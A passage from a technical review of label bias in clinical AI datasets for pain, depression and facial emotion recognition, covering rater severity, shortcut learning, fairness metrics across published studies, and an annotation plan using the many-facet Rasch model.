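| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.05 |

Going from two raters to 40, as in RAF-DB, removes 95% of the individual part and none of the shared part. The first few added raters bring most of that improvement. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reported a similar pattern in simulations of people marking objects in images: extra raters helped a lot at first and much less after about six to eight. A clinical team with two raters would therefore gain a lot from adding a few more, but has little reason to pay for 40.

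When the same two raters label the whole dataset, their average severity affects every label, so collecting more patients doesn't cancel it out. In the example, it would typically shift the whole dataset by 1.4 points (2/√2) on top of the shared error. If 1,000 patients each had two raters of their own, the dataset's average would typically shift by only 0.04 points (2/√2,000), although individual labels would be just as noisy.

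Raters who trained together also tend to make similar errors, so adding more of them helps less than the formula suggests. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same equation to this problem as to repeated frames. If the biases of twelve evaluators have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, while random noise falls to 29% of one evaluator's. Twelve nurses from one ward could therefore produce very stable scores that are nearly as biased as one nurse's.

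When raters vote on a category, adding raters can increase the error. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of missing a faint grimace. A majority of three raters would miss it 65% of the time, and a majority of 39 about 90% of the time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this effect in labelling experiments, where raters missed more targets when targets were rare. Groups usually did better than individuals, but worse at the most extreme target rates, where the average person was usually wrong. Pain is also rare in many recordings, so a large panel could confidently agree that a patient in pain shows none.

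In *Label quality in AffectNet*, Kim and Wallraven (2021) had 13 people re-label some of AffectNet's difficult images, which originally had one annotator each. The new labels shifted significantly towards "neutral" and "happy". Random mistakes would have gone in all directions, so the original labels apparently contained systematic errors too. But the new raters were different people, so their labels may partly reflect a different shared bias.

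### When each clinician sees mostly one group

Suppose everyone in groups A and B has equally severe pain, and two clinicians rate it. The first gives every patient a 7, and the second a 5.

| | Share rated by the first clinician | Share rated by the second clinician | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 6.6 |
| Group B | 20% | 80% | 5.4 |

Group A now appears to be in 1.2 points more pain, which is the 2-point difference between the clinicians multiplied by 0.8 − 0.2. Recruiting more patients in the same way would leave the false difference at 1.2 and make it look more certain. With many clinicians, each group would probably have a similar mix of strict and lenient raters, but with only two, a single coincidence can create a false difference this large.

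Researchers can find the error by comparing patients who saw the same clinician. The first clinician gave both groups a 7 and the second gave both a 5, so the difference between the groups disappears. This comparison depends on the 20% of patients who saw the other clinician. If each clinician had seen only one group, the groups' averages would be 7 and 5, and researchers couldn't tell from the data whether the clinicians or the patients differed.

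In a small study, even an 80/20 split may not be enough. With ten patients per group, each clinician sees only two people from the group they see less often. If patients' real pain has a standard deviation of 2 points, the comparison within clinicians has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, too wide to show whether a 1.2-point gap is false. With 100 patients per group, the margin is 0.7 points. A gap that remains could still come from a bias that both clinicians share.

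*DementiaBank-Emotion*, where mostly different people rated the patients and the healthy speakers, is a real example of this problem.

Having two raters score the same patient gives a more direct comparison. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, studied 1,259 examiners in a clinical examination for UK physicians. Two examiners watched each candidate with the same patient and marked independently, so a consistent difference between their marks had to come from the examiners. Examiner strictness accounted for about 12% of the variation in marks that the analysis attributed to candidates, tasks and examiners.

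The examiners didn't all have to work together. If A marks alongside B, and B alongside C, researchers can estimate how strict A is compared with C. But if A to D work only at one centre and E to H only at another, researchers can't put all eight on one scale. One shared session between A and E would connect the two groups, though the estimate would be imprecise. A dataset from two hospitals, each with its own clinician, has no such connection.

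McManus and colleagues also describe how plain averages could mislead. The most experienced UK examiners were the ones who helped to examine at centres abroad, where pass rates were often lower, so their average marks could make them look strict even if they were marking fairly. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend that all raters score the same small set of cases if most people can have only one rating.

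Many datasets don't let researchers check for this problem. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that evaluations of AI models typically use three to five ratings per item and lack identifiers that follow each rater across items. Without those identifiers, researchers can't tell whether one strict rater rated most of group B.

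Pandita and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two models, using social media comments that raters had labelled in batches of 20. When the simulation accounted for each batch having its own raters, it needed two to five times as many ratings to show that one model was better on most measures. The comments weren't clinical data, but hospital staff also tend to label recordings in batches.

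### Shortcuts in small datasets

A model may learn a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the labels but has nothing to do with the patient's condition. A small dataset makes shortcuts easier to learn, because it has fewer people to memorise and fewer cases that contradict an accidental pattern.

A model can use a patient's identity as a shortcut to predicting the label. Yeh and colleagues cut the DAIC-WOZ interviews into 6,545 speech segments and trained each model twice, on 5,117 segments each time. One training set included other segments from the 38 people in the test set, and the other included none of those people. The test segments were the same both times. One model, a fine-tuned Wav2Vec 2.0, classified 97.65% of the test segments correctly when its training set included the test speakers, but only 58.74% when it didn't.

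Even 58.74% may be little better than a constant answer. Another model in the study scored 54.76% in both conditions, and its results are consistent with giving the same answer every time. If it did, that answer was right for about 55% of the test segments. The most accurate model still reached 70.31% on new speakers, so the recordings may contain some real signs of depression.

Each participant had one interview and one label, so a model could predict the label by recognising the speaker. The Wav2Vec model's internal features identified the right speaker out of 38 in 91% of cases, though the model may have recognised the microphone or background noise as well as the voice. Either way, a model that memorises the recordings of three depressed Hispanic people learns little about how depression sounds in other Hispanic patients.

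Pain researchers face the same risk. Green and colleagues put frames from every shoulder patient in both the training and the test set, and their best model was 98% accurate. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random pain frame above a random frame without pain, was 0.997. *Pain in 3D* (2025) tested its system on people from the same archive who were not in the training data, and reports an AUROC of at least 0.86. The models were different, so we can't attribute the whole drop to patient identity, but only the second test shows how a system might perform on new patients.

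*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) made a closer comparison using voice recordings for Parkinson's disease. Letting the same people appear in both training and testing raised the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.20. The AUROC on new people was still about 0.69 to 0.78, so the models had learned something about the disease. But a model that predicted severity from repeated home recordings did no better on new patients than guessing the average severity. It had relied mainly on age, which helped it identify patients.

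A large drop in performance on new people could mean that a model relied on identity, but the model may also have learned too little to generalise, an objection that *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) discusses. One way to check is to shuffle the diagnoses between people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new diagnosis, and train again. The labels then contain no information about the disease, so a model that still predicts them well must be recognising people. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) credits this test to Chaibub Neto and colleagues.

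A model can also use sex as a shortcut. Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, point out that 17 of the 44 women in the DAIC-WOZ training set are depressed (39%), compared with 14 of the 63 men (22%), so a model can gain accuracy by detecting female voices. This wouldn't work on the test set, where about 30% of both sexes are depressed. In samples this small, chance differences in how people are split between the two sets can create or remove such a pattern.

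Bailey and Plumbley then trained on equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed men and women, with 14 people in each of the four groups. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. For a model that used the pitch and other frequencies in the voice, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.539, which suggests that its earlier predictions had relied on the speaker's sex. The training set was only slightly smaller, because the original method had already matched the numbers of depressed and non-depressed people.

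Models that used the raw sound changed less, and some improved slightly. But the team tested all of them on 35 people, including only five depressed men. Detecting one more or one fewer of these men would change a model's detection rate for depressed men by 20 percentage points, so the drop in F1 is weak evidence on its own.

The interviewer's questions can also indicate whether a participant is depressed. *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), a paper named after the dataset, showed that models could detect depression from the words of Ellie, the animated interviewer. The models relied mostly on the later part of the interview, where Ellie asked more personal questions about mental health. Interviewers often ask follow-up questions when they suspect a symptom, so the questions partly reveal what the participant has already said. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) found the same shortcut in the Italian Androids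 recordings and in E-DAIC, an extended version of DAIC-WOZ.

The hospital or clinic where a recording was made could have the same effect. If one clinic treats most of the severely depressed patients, a model could learn to recognise that clinic's microphone or lighting. If the clinic also treats most of the older patients, the error would affect one age group more than others. Direct evidence from emotion data is lacking, and the nearest evidence comes from medical images. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) warns that programs for detecting leukaemia can use differences in staining or image capture instead of the shape of the cells.

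### Fairness at different sample sizes

*Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), a study outside medicine, measured how fairness changes with the amount of training data. It trained programs on between 10,000 and 120,000 texts to predict occupations such as surgeon and physician. The differences between men and women were especially unstable with 10,000 or 20,000 texts. For surgeons, most of the small training samples produced a detection gap that favored one sex, but some produced a gap that favored the other.

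*A Self-Supervised Learning Pipeline for Demographically Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) increased a set of face images twentyfold, from 10,000 to 200,000. This reduced a measure of how much error rates differed between demographic groups by less than a quarter, from 9.12 to 7.05.

These results support the claim that small samples make bias less predictable, and give some evidence that they make it larger. But even the smallest training sets had 10,000 items, and neither study used recordings of patients. Researchers could repeat the experiment with clinical data by training models on 25, 50, 100 and 200 patients and testing them all on the same group of new patients. That group would have to be far larger than DAIC-WOZ, or the differences between the models would be smaller than the margin of error.

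## How models trained on these labels perform across patient groups

To find out whether a model works equally well for different groups, evaluators compare its predictions with the labels in each group. They mostly use three measures, in which "flagging" a person means predicting pain or depression:

- Equal opportunity: the model flags the same share of true cases in each group.
- Equalised odds: the model meets equal opportunity and also raises false alarms at the same rate in each group.
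- Disparate impact: the share of one group that the model flags, divided by the share of the other group that it flags.

In practice a "true case" is anyone whose label says so. An invented example shows what happens when raters overlook some of the pain in one group and a model learns their labels perfectly:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Really in pain | 50 | 50 |
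| Labelled "pain" | 50 | 35 |
| Flagged by the model | 50 | 35 |
| Labelled cases that the model flags | 100% | 100% |
| Real cases that the model flags | 100% | 70% |

The model raises no false alarms, so it meets equal opportunity and equalised odds exactly, yet it misses 15 people in group B who are in pain. Disparate impact is 35/50 = 0.7, which might alert an evaluator. But it would also be 0.7 if only 35 people in group B had been in pain and every label were correct. US hiring guidance uses 0.8 as a warning line (the "80% rule"). *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments* (Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues, 2024) reports that there is otherwise no consensus on how much unfairness is acceptable.

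To separate label bias from other causes, researchers have to change only the labels or check the model against a measure of pain or mood that doesn't share the labels' errors, and very few audits do either.

### Changing the labels and retraining

Chen and Joo came closest in 2021, when they trained an image classifier to recognise happy faces using ExpW, one of the web collections in which raters called women "happy" more readily than men with the same facial movements. They tested the classifier on posed photographs from the Chicago Face Database, after removing some photographs of happy women so that 36.3% of the photographs of each sex showed happy faces. A fair model would therefore label about the same share of men and women happy.

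Then, for each combination of raised cheeks and raised lip corners in the training data, they relabelled some randomly chosen "unhappy" men as "happy" and some "happy" women as "unhappy", until the same share of men and women was labelled "happy". They trained a second model on the new labels.

| Training labels | Women predicted "happy" | Men predicted "happy" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.2% | 33.4% | 5.7 points |
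| Equalised | 36.6% | 36.0% | 0.5 points |

The test faces were the same both times, so differences in how men and women posed can't explain why the gap nearly vanished. The gap also didn't reverse, which might have happened if the relabelling had removed a real difference along with the bias.

However, Chen and Joo also changed the training images. They trained the first model on the raw dataset and the second on a balanced subset, with 3,000 images of each sex for every combination of movements. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the new mix of faces. The new mix probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because in a separate comparison, four methods designed mainly for composition bias left about half of the gap or more.

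The size of the drop is uncertain too, since the table compares only two models. When the team trained five models on random samples of 20,000 images with the original labels, the gap averaged 5.9 points, with a spread of 3.5. A smaller kind of network had a steadier gap of 7.9 points, with a spread of 0.9. This is good evidence that models learn the raters' bias, but the reduction from 5.7 to 0.5 may not be typical. The experiment included no patients and covered only happiness.

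Biased labels can also spread from one dataset to the next. A program trained on AffectNet's hand-labelled photographs was used to label about 540,000 more. Among faces with neither raised cheeks nor raised lip corners, the program labelled 15.1% of the men and 23.6% of the women happy. This 8.5-point gap is more than twice the 3.9-point gap in the hand-labelled photographs. For faces with only raised lip corners, the gap was smaller in the program's labels (6.2 points) than in the hand labels (11.7 points). Models trained on the program's labels therefore learn from an imperfect copy of the raters' labelling habits.

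### Race, skin tone and age in face-reading systems

Later audits have covered more groups and more models, but none of them repeats the relabelling test. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, took one model trained on AffectNet and another trained on RAF-DB and ran both on FairFace, a collection of about 108,000 photographs with observers' judgements of each person's race. They sampled 2,650 predictions and looked at the faces that the models had classified as angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. Many of these people were smiling:

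| Observed race | Share smiling among faces the models called negative |
|---|---|
| White | 23.4% |
| Latino | 29.8% |
| Black | 33.0% |
| Indian | 35.2% |
| East Asian | 35.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% |

Khan and Stinson report a similar pattern for people with dark skin. These percentages don't directly measure whether the models misread smiles more often on faces that aren't White. Suppose that a model misreads 5% of all smiles as negative and correctly recognises two-thirds of negative expressions, whatever the person's race. In a group with 600 smiling and 150 angry or sad faces, it would label 130 faces negative, and 30 of them (23%) would be smiling. In a group with 720 smiling and 90 angry or sad faces, it would label 96 negative, and 36 of them (38%) would be smiling. The model's error rates would be the same for both groups, and the gap would come from the different mix of expressions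 in the photographs. Comparing the share of smiles misread in each group would show whether the models misread them more often in one group than another.

If the models do misread these smiles more often, a shortage of some groups in the training photographs is at least as plausible a cause as the raters' labels, because Chen and Joo found no consistent racial pattern in how raters labelled smiles.

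The results on skin tone are mixed. Jiang and colleagues report that in their earlier test on 3,446 facial images, emotion recognition accuracy did not differ significantly between any two skin tones.

Li, Yeh and Huang (2023), in *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, tested two widely used programs, the commercial FaceReader 9 and the free DeepFace, on posed photographs from two Western and two Taiwanese collections. To avoid ambiguous pictures, they kept only those on which at least 90% of human raters agreed. For the Taiwanese faces they even switched FaceReader to its East Asian setting. The table gives the share of happy, sad, angry and surprised faces that each program classified correctly:

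| Faces | FaceReader | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 99.6% | 87.1% |
| Taiwanese, all | 89.0% | 76.5% |
| Taiwanese, younger | 91.8% | 79.9% |
| Taiwanese, older | 77.3% | 61.0% |

Neither FaceReader nor DeepFace was significantly more accurate for one sex than for the other. Both were much less accurate for older adults, and FaceReader recognised only 3 of the 12 angry older faces. Age also accounts for some of the difference in accuracy between Western and Taiwanese faces, because only the Taiwanese collections included older adults. Without them, the difference falls from about 11 points to 8 for FaceReader and 7 for DeepFace.

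The accuracy gap between groups was small only for happiness. FaceReader recognised 95.5% of happy Taiwanese faces and 100% of happy Western ones, but 58.7% of sad Taiwanese faces and 100% of sad Western ones. Most clinical systems are meant to detect low mood and pain, so good results on happy faces offer little reassurance.

Li and colleagues think the programs were trained mostly on young Western faces, which would make this composition bias. But they didn't examine the training data, and their rule for choosing pictures was looser for one of the Taiwanese collections because it treated four averages, one for each combination of sex and age group, as the raters. These averages can agree on a picture even when many individual raters disagreed about it. FaceReader did worst on this collection, with 78.3% correct compared with 92.8% on the other Taiwanese collection, which used professional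 actors. The people in the Taiwanese pictures may also have posed anger and sadness differently, which would be a real difference in expression.

*Faces of Fairness* compared seven models and four image collections from the web, including AffectNet and RAF-DB. AffectNet had the most demographic bias overall. Two transformer models, ViT and CLIP, were the least fair, although they were often at least as accurate as the others. The dataset scores can't identify label bias, because they rise whenever emotions and demographics are correlated, whether raters were biased or one group really smiled more in the photographs.

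### Pain in men and women

Green and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet investigated fairness in automated pain detection. They trained four models on the shoulder archive and compared results for its 12 men and 13 women. These rates come from their published counts of test frames:

| Model | Pain frames detected, men | Pain frames detected, women | False alarms, men | False alarms, women |
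|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 94.8% | 97.4% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Convolutional network | 85.5% | 93.5% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 83.0% | 90.6% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Non-linear support vector machine | 81.4% | 90.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

All four models predicted pain more readily for women, so they detected more of the women's pain but also raised more false alarms. Overall accuracy hides this difference because most frames show no pain and every model gets nearly all of those right. For example, the non-linear support vector machine had the smallest difference in accuracy between the sexes (0.3 points) but the largest difference in pain detection (9.1 points).

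Disparate impact is also misleading here because 11.5% of the men's test frames are labeled "pain", compared with 23.2% of the women's. A model that made no errors would therefore call men's frames "pain" half as often as women's, and its ratio of 0.50 would look like severe bias. The models' actual ratios were 0.46 to 0.51.

The vision transformer had the smallest gap in detection, but *Faces of Fairness* ranked vision transformers among the least fair models at recognizing emotions. Developers therefore can't assume that a design that is fair on one task will be fair on another.

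The experiment's main weakness is that frames of every patient appear in both the training and the test set, so the results measure how well the models perform on the 25 people they were trained on. On new patients, the gap between the sexes could be larger or smaller, or could favour men.

The imbalance between women and men in the training data is a likely cause of the gap. About two-thirds of the pain frames came from women. The team added artificial pain frames to balance "pain" and "no pain", which increased the imbalance between the sexes to 27,384 training images of women and 20,630 of men.

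The experiment can't reveal errors in the labels. If the coders overlooked faint grimaces more often in men, the models would learn to do the same, and their scores would not drop. The archive contains the patients' own pain ratings for each video, so researchers could check whether men and women with the same rating get the same predictions. That would show whether the labels and models together underestimate pain in one sex, but it wouldn't separate the coders' errors from a real difference in how men and women show pain.

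### Depression models on one set of interviews

Several fairness studies of depression use the DAIC-WOZ interviews or their extended version and take the participants' own PHQ-8 answers as labels. Because no outside rater assigned these labels, the main risk of label bias is that groups with the same level of depression answer the questionnaire differently.

*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* compared two ways of classifying the transcripts. The team trained Mental-RoBERTa, a language model, further on the interviews and tested it on participants it hadn't seen. They gave GPT-4o-mini, an older general-purpose model, instructions and one labelled interview as an example. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of depressed people detected and the share of other people correctly cleared (guessing gives 0.5).

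| Group | Mental-RoBERTa | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Men | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| White | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| African American | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Hispanic | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Mental-RoBERTa detected 53% of the depressed women, 39% of the depressed men and none of the three depressed Hispanic participants. It did best for White participants, while GPT-4o-mini did best for African Americans. Both models were tested on the same people and labels, so the labels alone can't explain why the groups ranked differently. GPT-4o-mini was given only one label at a time, so it can't have learned its group differences from the dataset. But only nine African American participants counted as depressed, so a few different answers could change the ranking.

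The paper calls its fairness measure "equalized odds", but the measure is 1 minus the difference in detection rates between groups, which leaves out false alarms. A model that flagged everyone would score a perfect 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.93 for men and women because it detected 74% of the depressed men and 81% of the depressed women. The balanced accuracies imply that it also wrongly flagged about 36% of the men who weren't depressed and 23% of the women who weren't, but this larger difference doesn't affect the score.

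The text describes the difference in detection between men and women as statistically significant, but the paper's table gives p = 0.070, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The test also compares 20 runs on largely the same participants, so it shows how much the results change with the example in the prompt but gives little evidence of how they would change with new patients. The paper counts 15 fewer depressed people than another study of the same data, so some of the "false alarms" may have been correct.

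*Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* examined models that use the audio recordings. The training set had the imbalance that Bailey and Plumbley described, with depression in 38% of the women and 24% of the men. The test set had 24 women and 23 men, according to the paper's table, with seven depressed people of each sex. The text gives "7 out of 25" for the men, but the 25 is evidently an error, since the 30.4% rate it also gives matches 7 out of 23.

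The paper reports only summary scores for its two uncorrected models, but with so few people it is possible to work out the counts behind them:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| First model: depressed people detected | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| First model: false alarms | 6 of 17 | 2 of 16 |
| Second model: depressed people detected | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Second model: false alarms | 4 of 17 | 1 of 16 |

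The first model flagged 11 of the 24 women and 4 of the 23 men, a disparate impact of 2.6. The second model's disparate impact was 1.9. The first model was right about 67% of the women and 70% of the men, so by accuracy alone it would seem fair, or slightly better for men. It missed some depressed men but raised few false alarms among the other men, which kept its accuracy for men from falling below its accuracy for women.

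The imbalance in the training set is the most likely source, especially since both models received the speaker's sex as an input. Whether that counts as bias depends on why more of the women were depressed. Depression is more common among women in the general population, so the models may have learned a real difference but given it too much weight when classifying individuals. If men under-report their symptoms, the labels would exaggerate the difference in both the training and test sets, and the scores would not show it. With seven depressed people of each sex, even the first model's 43-point gap in detection could be due to chance.

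The extended interviews produced a different pattern in Estevez, Ortega and Miguel (2026), in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*. Their best model used 15 features of the voice and of the timing of answers, and classified 82% of 54 test participants correctly. Always answering "not depressed" would have been right for 67%. To compare groups, the team divided the model's errors by the errors that someone would make by always giving the group's more common answer, so lower scores are better. The scores also reveal roughly how many errors the model made, averaged over ten runs:

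| Age | Women: score | Women: errors | Men: score | Men: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.67 | 2.0 of 6 | 0.33 | 1.0 of 7 |
| 30–45 | 0.83 | 3.3 of 8 | 0.37 | 1.1 of 6 |
| Over 45 | 0.37 | 1.1 of 10 | 0.55 | 1.1 of 17 |

Estevez and colleagues conclude that the model favours young and middle-aged men and older women. They also warn that the groups are small and unbalanced. Among people under 30, for example, the error counts for the two sexes differ by only one.

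The poor score for older men is mostly due to the formula. Only two of the 17 were depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would produce just two errors, and the model's one error looks bad by comparison. The model's error rate was lower for older men (6%) than for any other group. Still, if the error was usually a missed case, the model overlooked about half of the depressed men over 45, so the poor score may reflect a real weakness.

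Both text models performed better for women and this voice model performed better for men, although the studies shared many of the same interviews and used the same questionnaire. One consistent bias in the PHQ-8 labels is therefore unlikely to have produced all of the gaps. The type of model, the kind of input and chance variation in a small test set are at least as likely to have caused them.

### Mothers and patients on video

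*Context Matters* tested whether a fairness result from one setting holds in another. It used videos of 148 low-income mothers, each discussing a family problem with her child, and the Pittsburgh set of 50 patients talking to clinicians. It compared a deep-learning model, which learns which facial features to use, with simpler models that used measured facial muscle movements, head and face motion, or both.

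The study measured fairness with the equalised odds ratio, which compares detection rates and false alarm rates between groups. For each rate, the lower group's figure is divided by the higher group's, and the smaller of the two results is the model's score. A score of 1 is perfectly fair by this measure, because both rates are the same across groups. If a model detects 80% of cases in one group and 60% in the other, the first ratio is 0.75. If its false alarm rates are 10% and 20%, the second ratio is 0.5, which becomes the score.

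| Input | Mothers, by race | Patients, by race | Patients, by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features found by deep learning | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Muscle movements | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Head and face motion | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Muscle movements and motion | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The model based on muscle movements was the least fair for the mothers and the fairest for the patients. According to the paper's abstract, the simpler approach was significantly fairer than deep learning in the patient interviews, which fits the table. The paper's conclusion mistakenly swaps the two settings. The table has no margins of error, and the racial comparison among patients depends on 16 recorded sessions from seven non-White people. "Non-White" also combines Black, Asian, Native American and other patients, whose results might differ.

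None of the models detected depression well, with balanced accuracy ranging from 0.47 to 0.63. A weak model can easily look fair, because even random guesses would give a fairness ratio close to 1. When the team trained a model in one setting and tested it in the other, balanced accuracy fell to between 0.45 and 0.54, so a model's accuracy and fairness in one clinic may not carry over to another.

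The two settings also define depression differently. Mothers in the depressed group needed a history of treatment as well as recent symptoms, while the comparison group had never been treated and had few symptoms. A mother with severe but untreated depression would be in neither group. If non-White mothers had less access to treatment, more of their depression would be missing from the data, which is a form of composition bias. The patients' labels came from interviewers' Hamilton scores, which could reflect the interviewers' own habits. The results don't show how much either factor contributed.

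### Similar labels, different performance

The remote-assessment study by Jiang and colleagues examined the labels as well as the models. The team interviewed 73 people in the United States by video call. A psychiatrist and clinical team concluded that 51 had a current or recent mental health condition and 22 did not. Participants also filled in questionnaires on depression and anxiety. Neither their answers nor the clinicians' labels differed significantly by race, sex, age or education.

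Researchers trained separate models on facial expressions, voice, words and heart rate, which software estimated from video, and then combined them. Overall, the models did better for men than for women, for people aged 40 or over than for younger people, and for White participants than for Black and Asian participants. They also did better for people with less education, except when they relied on the emotional tone of the words, in which case they did better for people with more education. Of these four characteristics, race had the largest fairness gaps.

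Jiang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for these differences in performance, but the values come from 100 rounds of training and testing on the same 73 people. These p-values show that the differences were consistent within this group, but they are much weaker evidence that the differences would appear in another. The team left Hispanic and non-binary participants out of the relevant comparisons because there were only two of each.

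Younger people were the majority, but the models did worse for them, which does not fit the idea that a model simply works best for whichever group supplied the most data. The result is also harder to explain by a shortcut like the one in the DAIC-WOZ training set, where women were more often depressed. A model gains little by guessing from someone's sex or race if every group has a similar share of ill people.

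Differences in performance may also come from the signals the models use. Speech recognition makes more errors for some racial groups, which would make their transcripts less accurate, and software that estimates heart rate from small changes in skin colour may work less well on darker skin. Jiang and colleagues raise both possibilities but tested neither. They found no significant difference in video quality between groups. The signs of mental illness may also differ between groups, and the models may have learned those typical of only some groups.

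The labels could still be biased, because similar rates of diagnosis don't prove that the right people were labelled ill. For example, if 70% of one group and 80% of another were ill, and clinicians missed one in eight ill people only in the second group, 70% of each group would be labelled ill. The study could also have missed a moderate difference in the labels because the comparison group had only 22 people. If a second clinical team assessed the same people without seeing the first diagnoses, comparing the two sets of diagnoses could show how reliable the labels were in each group, but it would not reveal a bias that both teams shared.

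## Ways to prevent and correct label bias

A team has the most control over label bias before anyone rates a recording. If it plans who rates which patient and keeps each rater's answers, it can later estimate how strict each rater was, which it can't do from one merged score per patient.

### Choosing raters and keeping their answers

Averaging scores from six nurses on one ward reduces the effect of their individual biases, but not of the biases they share. Physiotherapists or patients' relatives may make different errors, so replacing some of the nurses with them can reduce the shared bias. Suppose nurses score one group of patients 1.5 points too low and relatives score it 0.5 points too high. A panel with equal numbers of each would score the group 0.5 points too low. If relatives also scored it 1.5 points too low, the mixed panel would have the same error as the nurses alone.

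To check whether the raters are biased, the team needs a measure that doesn't come from them. The best one is usually the patient's own rating of the same moment, given right after the recording. The team should store it in a separate column and not average it into the observers' score. If observers rate pain 1 point lower than younger patients do and 3 points lower than older patients do, the difference may come from the raters, the patients' expressions or the way patients use the scale. The team should therefore investigate the gap rather than use it to adjust the scores. For patients who can't report their pain, the team can at least compare ratings at rest with ratings during a movement known to hurt.

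Older faces can look tense at rest, so it also helps to record a few seconds of each patient's neutral face. *SynPAIN* describes a pain model called PwCT that compares every new image with a neutral picture of the same person.

Calibration sessions can fix disagreements about what the rules mean. Agreement in DementiaBank-Emotion rose after a calibration session, although the recordings and raters had also changed. A session can't show that the agreed rules are right, and a senior clinician may sway the others. Raters should score the practice clips alone before they discuss them. Some clips should show patients who looked calm but reported severe pain, so that the raters learn what they all miss.

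*Another Approach to Agreement Measurement and Prediction with Emotion Annotations* (Du and Hoste, 2025) gives a good reason to keep every individual rating. Four trained students rated 94 YouTube clips, each about ten seconds long, from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Agreement was measured with kappa, which counted a one-point difference as heavily as a four-point one. For clips with picture, sound and text together, kappa was only 0.27, yet pairs of raters were within one point of each other 88% of the time.

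Agreement within one point 88% of the time is less impressive than it sounds, because two people picking numbers at random would reach 52%, or 78% if they used only the three middle numbers. The measure also ignores direction, so a rater who always scored one point below a colleague would count as agreeing perfectly. Anyone with the individual ratings can calculate the signed differences and find the rater who scores lower.

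One of the four raters labelled the clips again after 114 and 290 days. As expected, this person's answers matched their own earlier answers more often than other people's. Du and Hoste used the repeat ratings to measure consistency, but a clinical team could also use such ratings to check whether a rater has become stricter over time.

### A plan for 60 patients and six raters

Having all six raters score all 60 patients would take 360 ratings. The following plan needs 210:

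| Task | Patients | Raters for each patient | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared set | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| Rotating pairs | 45 | 2 | 90 |
| Repeats after several weeks | 5 from the shared set | 6 | 30 |

Six raters can form 15 pairs, and each pair scores three patients. Every rater scores 30 patients, five of them twice. The shared set should include patients from every group the team wants to compare, and each rater's pairs should cover a similar mix of groups. Each rater gets the clips in a different random order and isn't told the diagnosis.

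At three minutes per clip, the ratings take 10.5 hours. A two-hour calibration session and a half-hour refresher for six people add 15 hours. If raters earn 50 euros an hour, the whole plan costs about 1,300 euros.

If a rater's scores vary by about 1.5 points for reasons other than severity, the plan would estimate each rater's strictness relative to the panel average to within about half a point. That is precise enough to detect a clinician who scores two points below everyone else, but not one who scores a quarter of a point lower.

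More ratings can't make up for having few patients. With 30 patients in each of two groups and a standard deviation of 2 points in pain between patients, the margin of error for a difference between the groups is about 1 point. The plan keeps one or two annotators' habits from skewing the labels, but it can't establish that a model trained on those labels is fair.

### Merging the ratings

Majority vote gives every rater equal weight and discards the minority's answers. It works well when raters are about equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes. When some raters judge more severely than others, the label depends on who rated the patient.

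The many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's severity and adjusts for it. Examination boards use it to correct marks for strict examiners. For ratings of "pain" or "no pain", its simplest form is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − s

where P is the chance that the rater calls a clip painful, θ is how much pain the patient shows and s is the rater's severity. Suppose a lenient rater (s = −1) sees pain in 73% of patient A's clips. The left side is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so θ is 1 + (−1) = 0. A strict rater (s = 1) sees pain in half of patient B's clips. The left side is 0, so θ is 0 + 1 = 1. Patient B shows more pain than patient A, despite getting fewer "pain" ratings.

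Software estimates all the θ and s values together from the patients that raters have in common, which is why the plan includes a shared set and rotating pairs.

The equation also shows why the model can't remove a bias that all raters share. If every s and every θ rises by 1, θ − s stays the same, and so do all the predicted ratings. The data can't show whether the raters are strict or the patients are in little pain, so the software sets the average severity to zero.

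The same is true of bias against one group. If all six raters are stricter with older patients, the model fits the ratings just as well by giving every older patient a θ that is too low. If only one rater is stricter with them, a version of the model with a separate severity for each patient group can detect the difference by comparing that rater with the other five.

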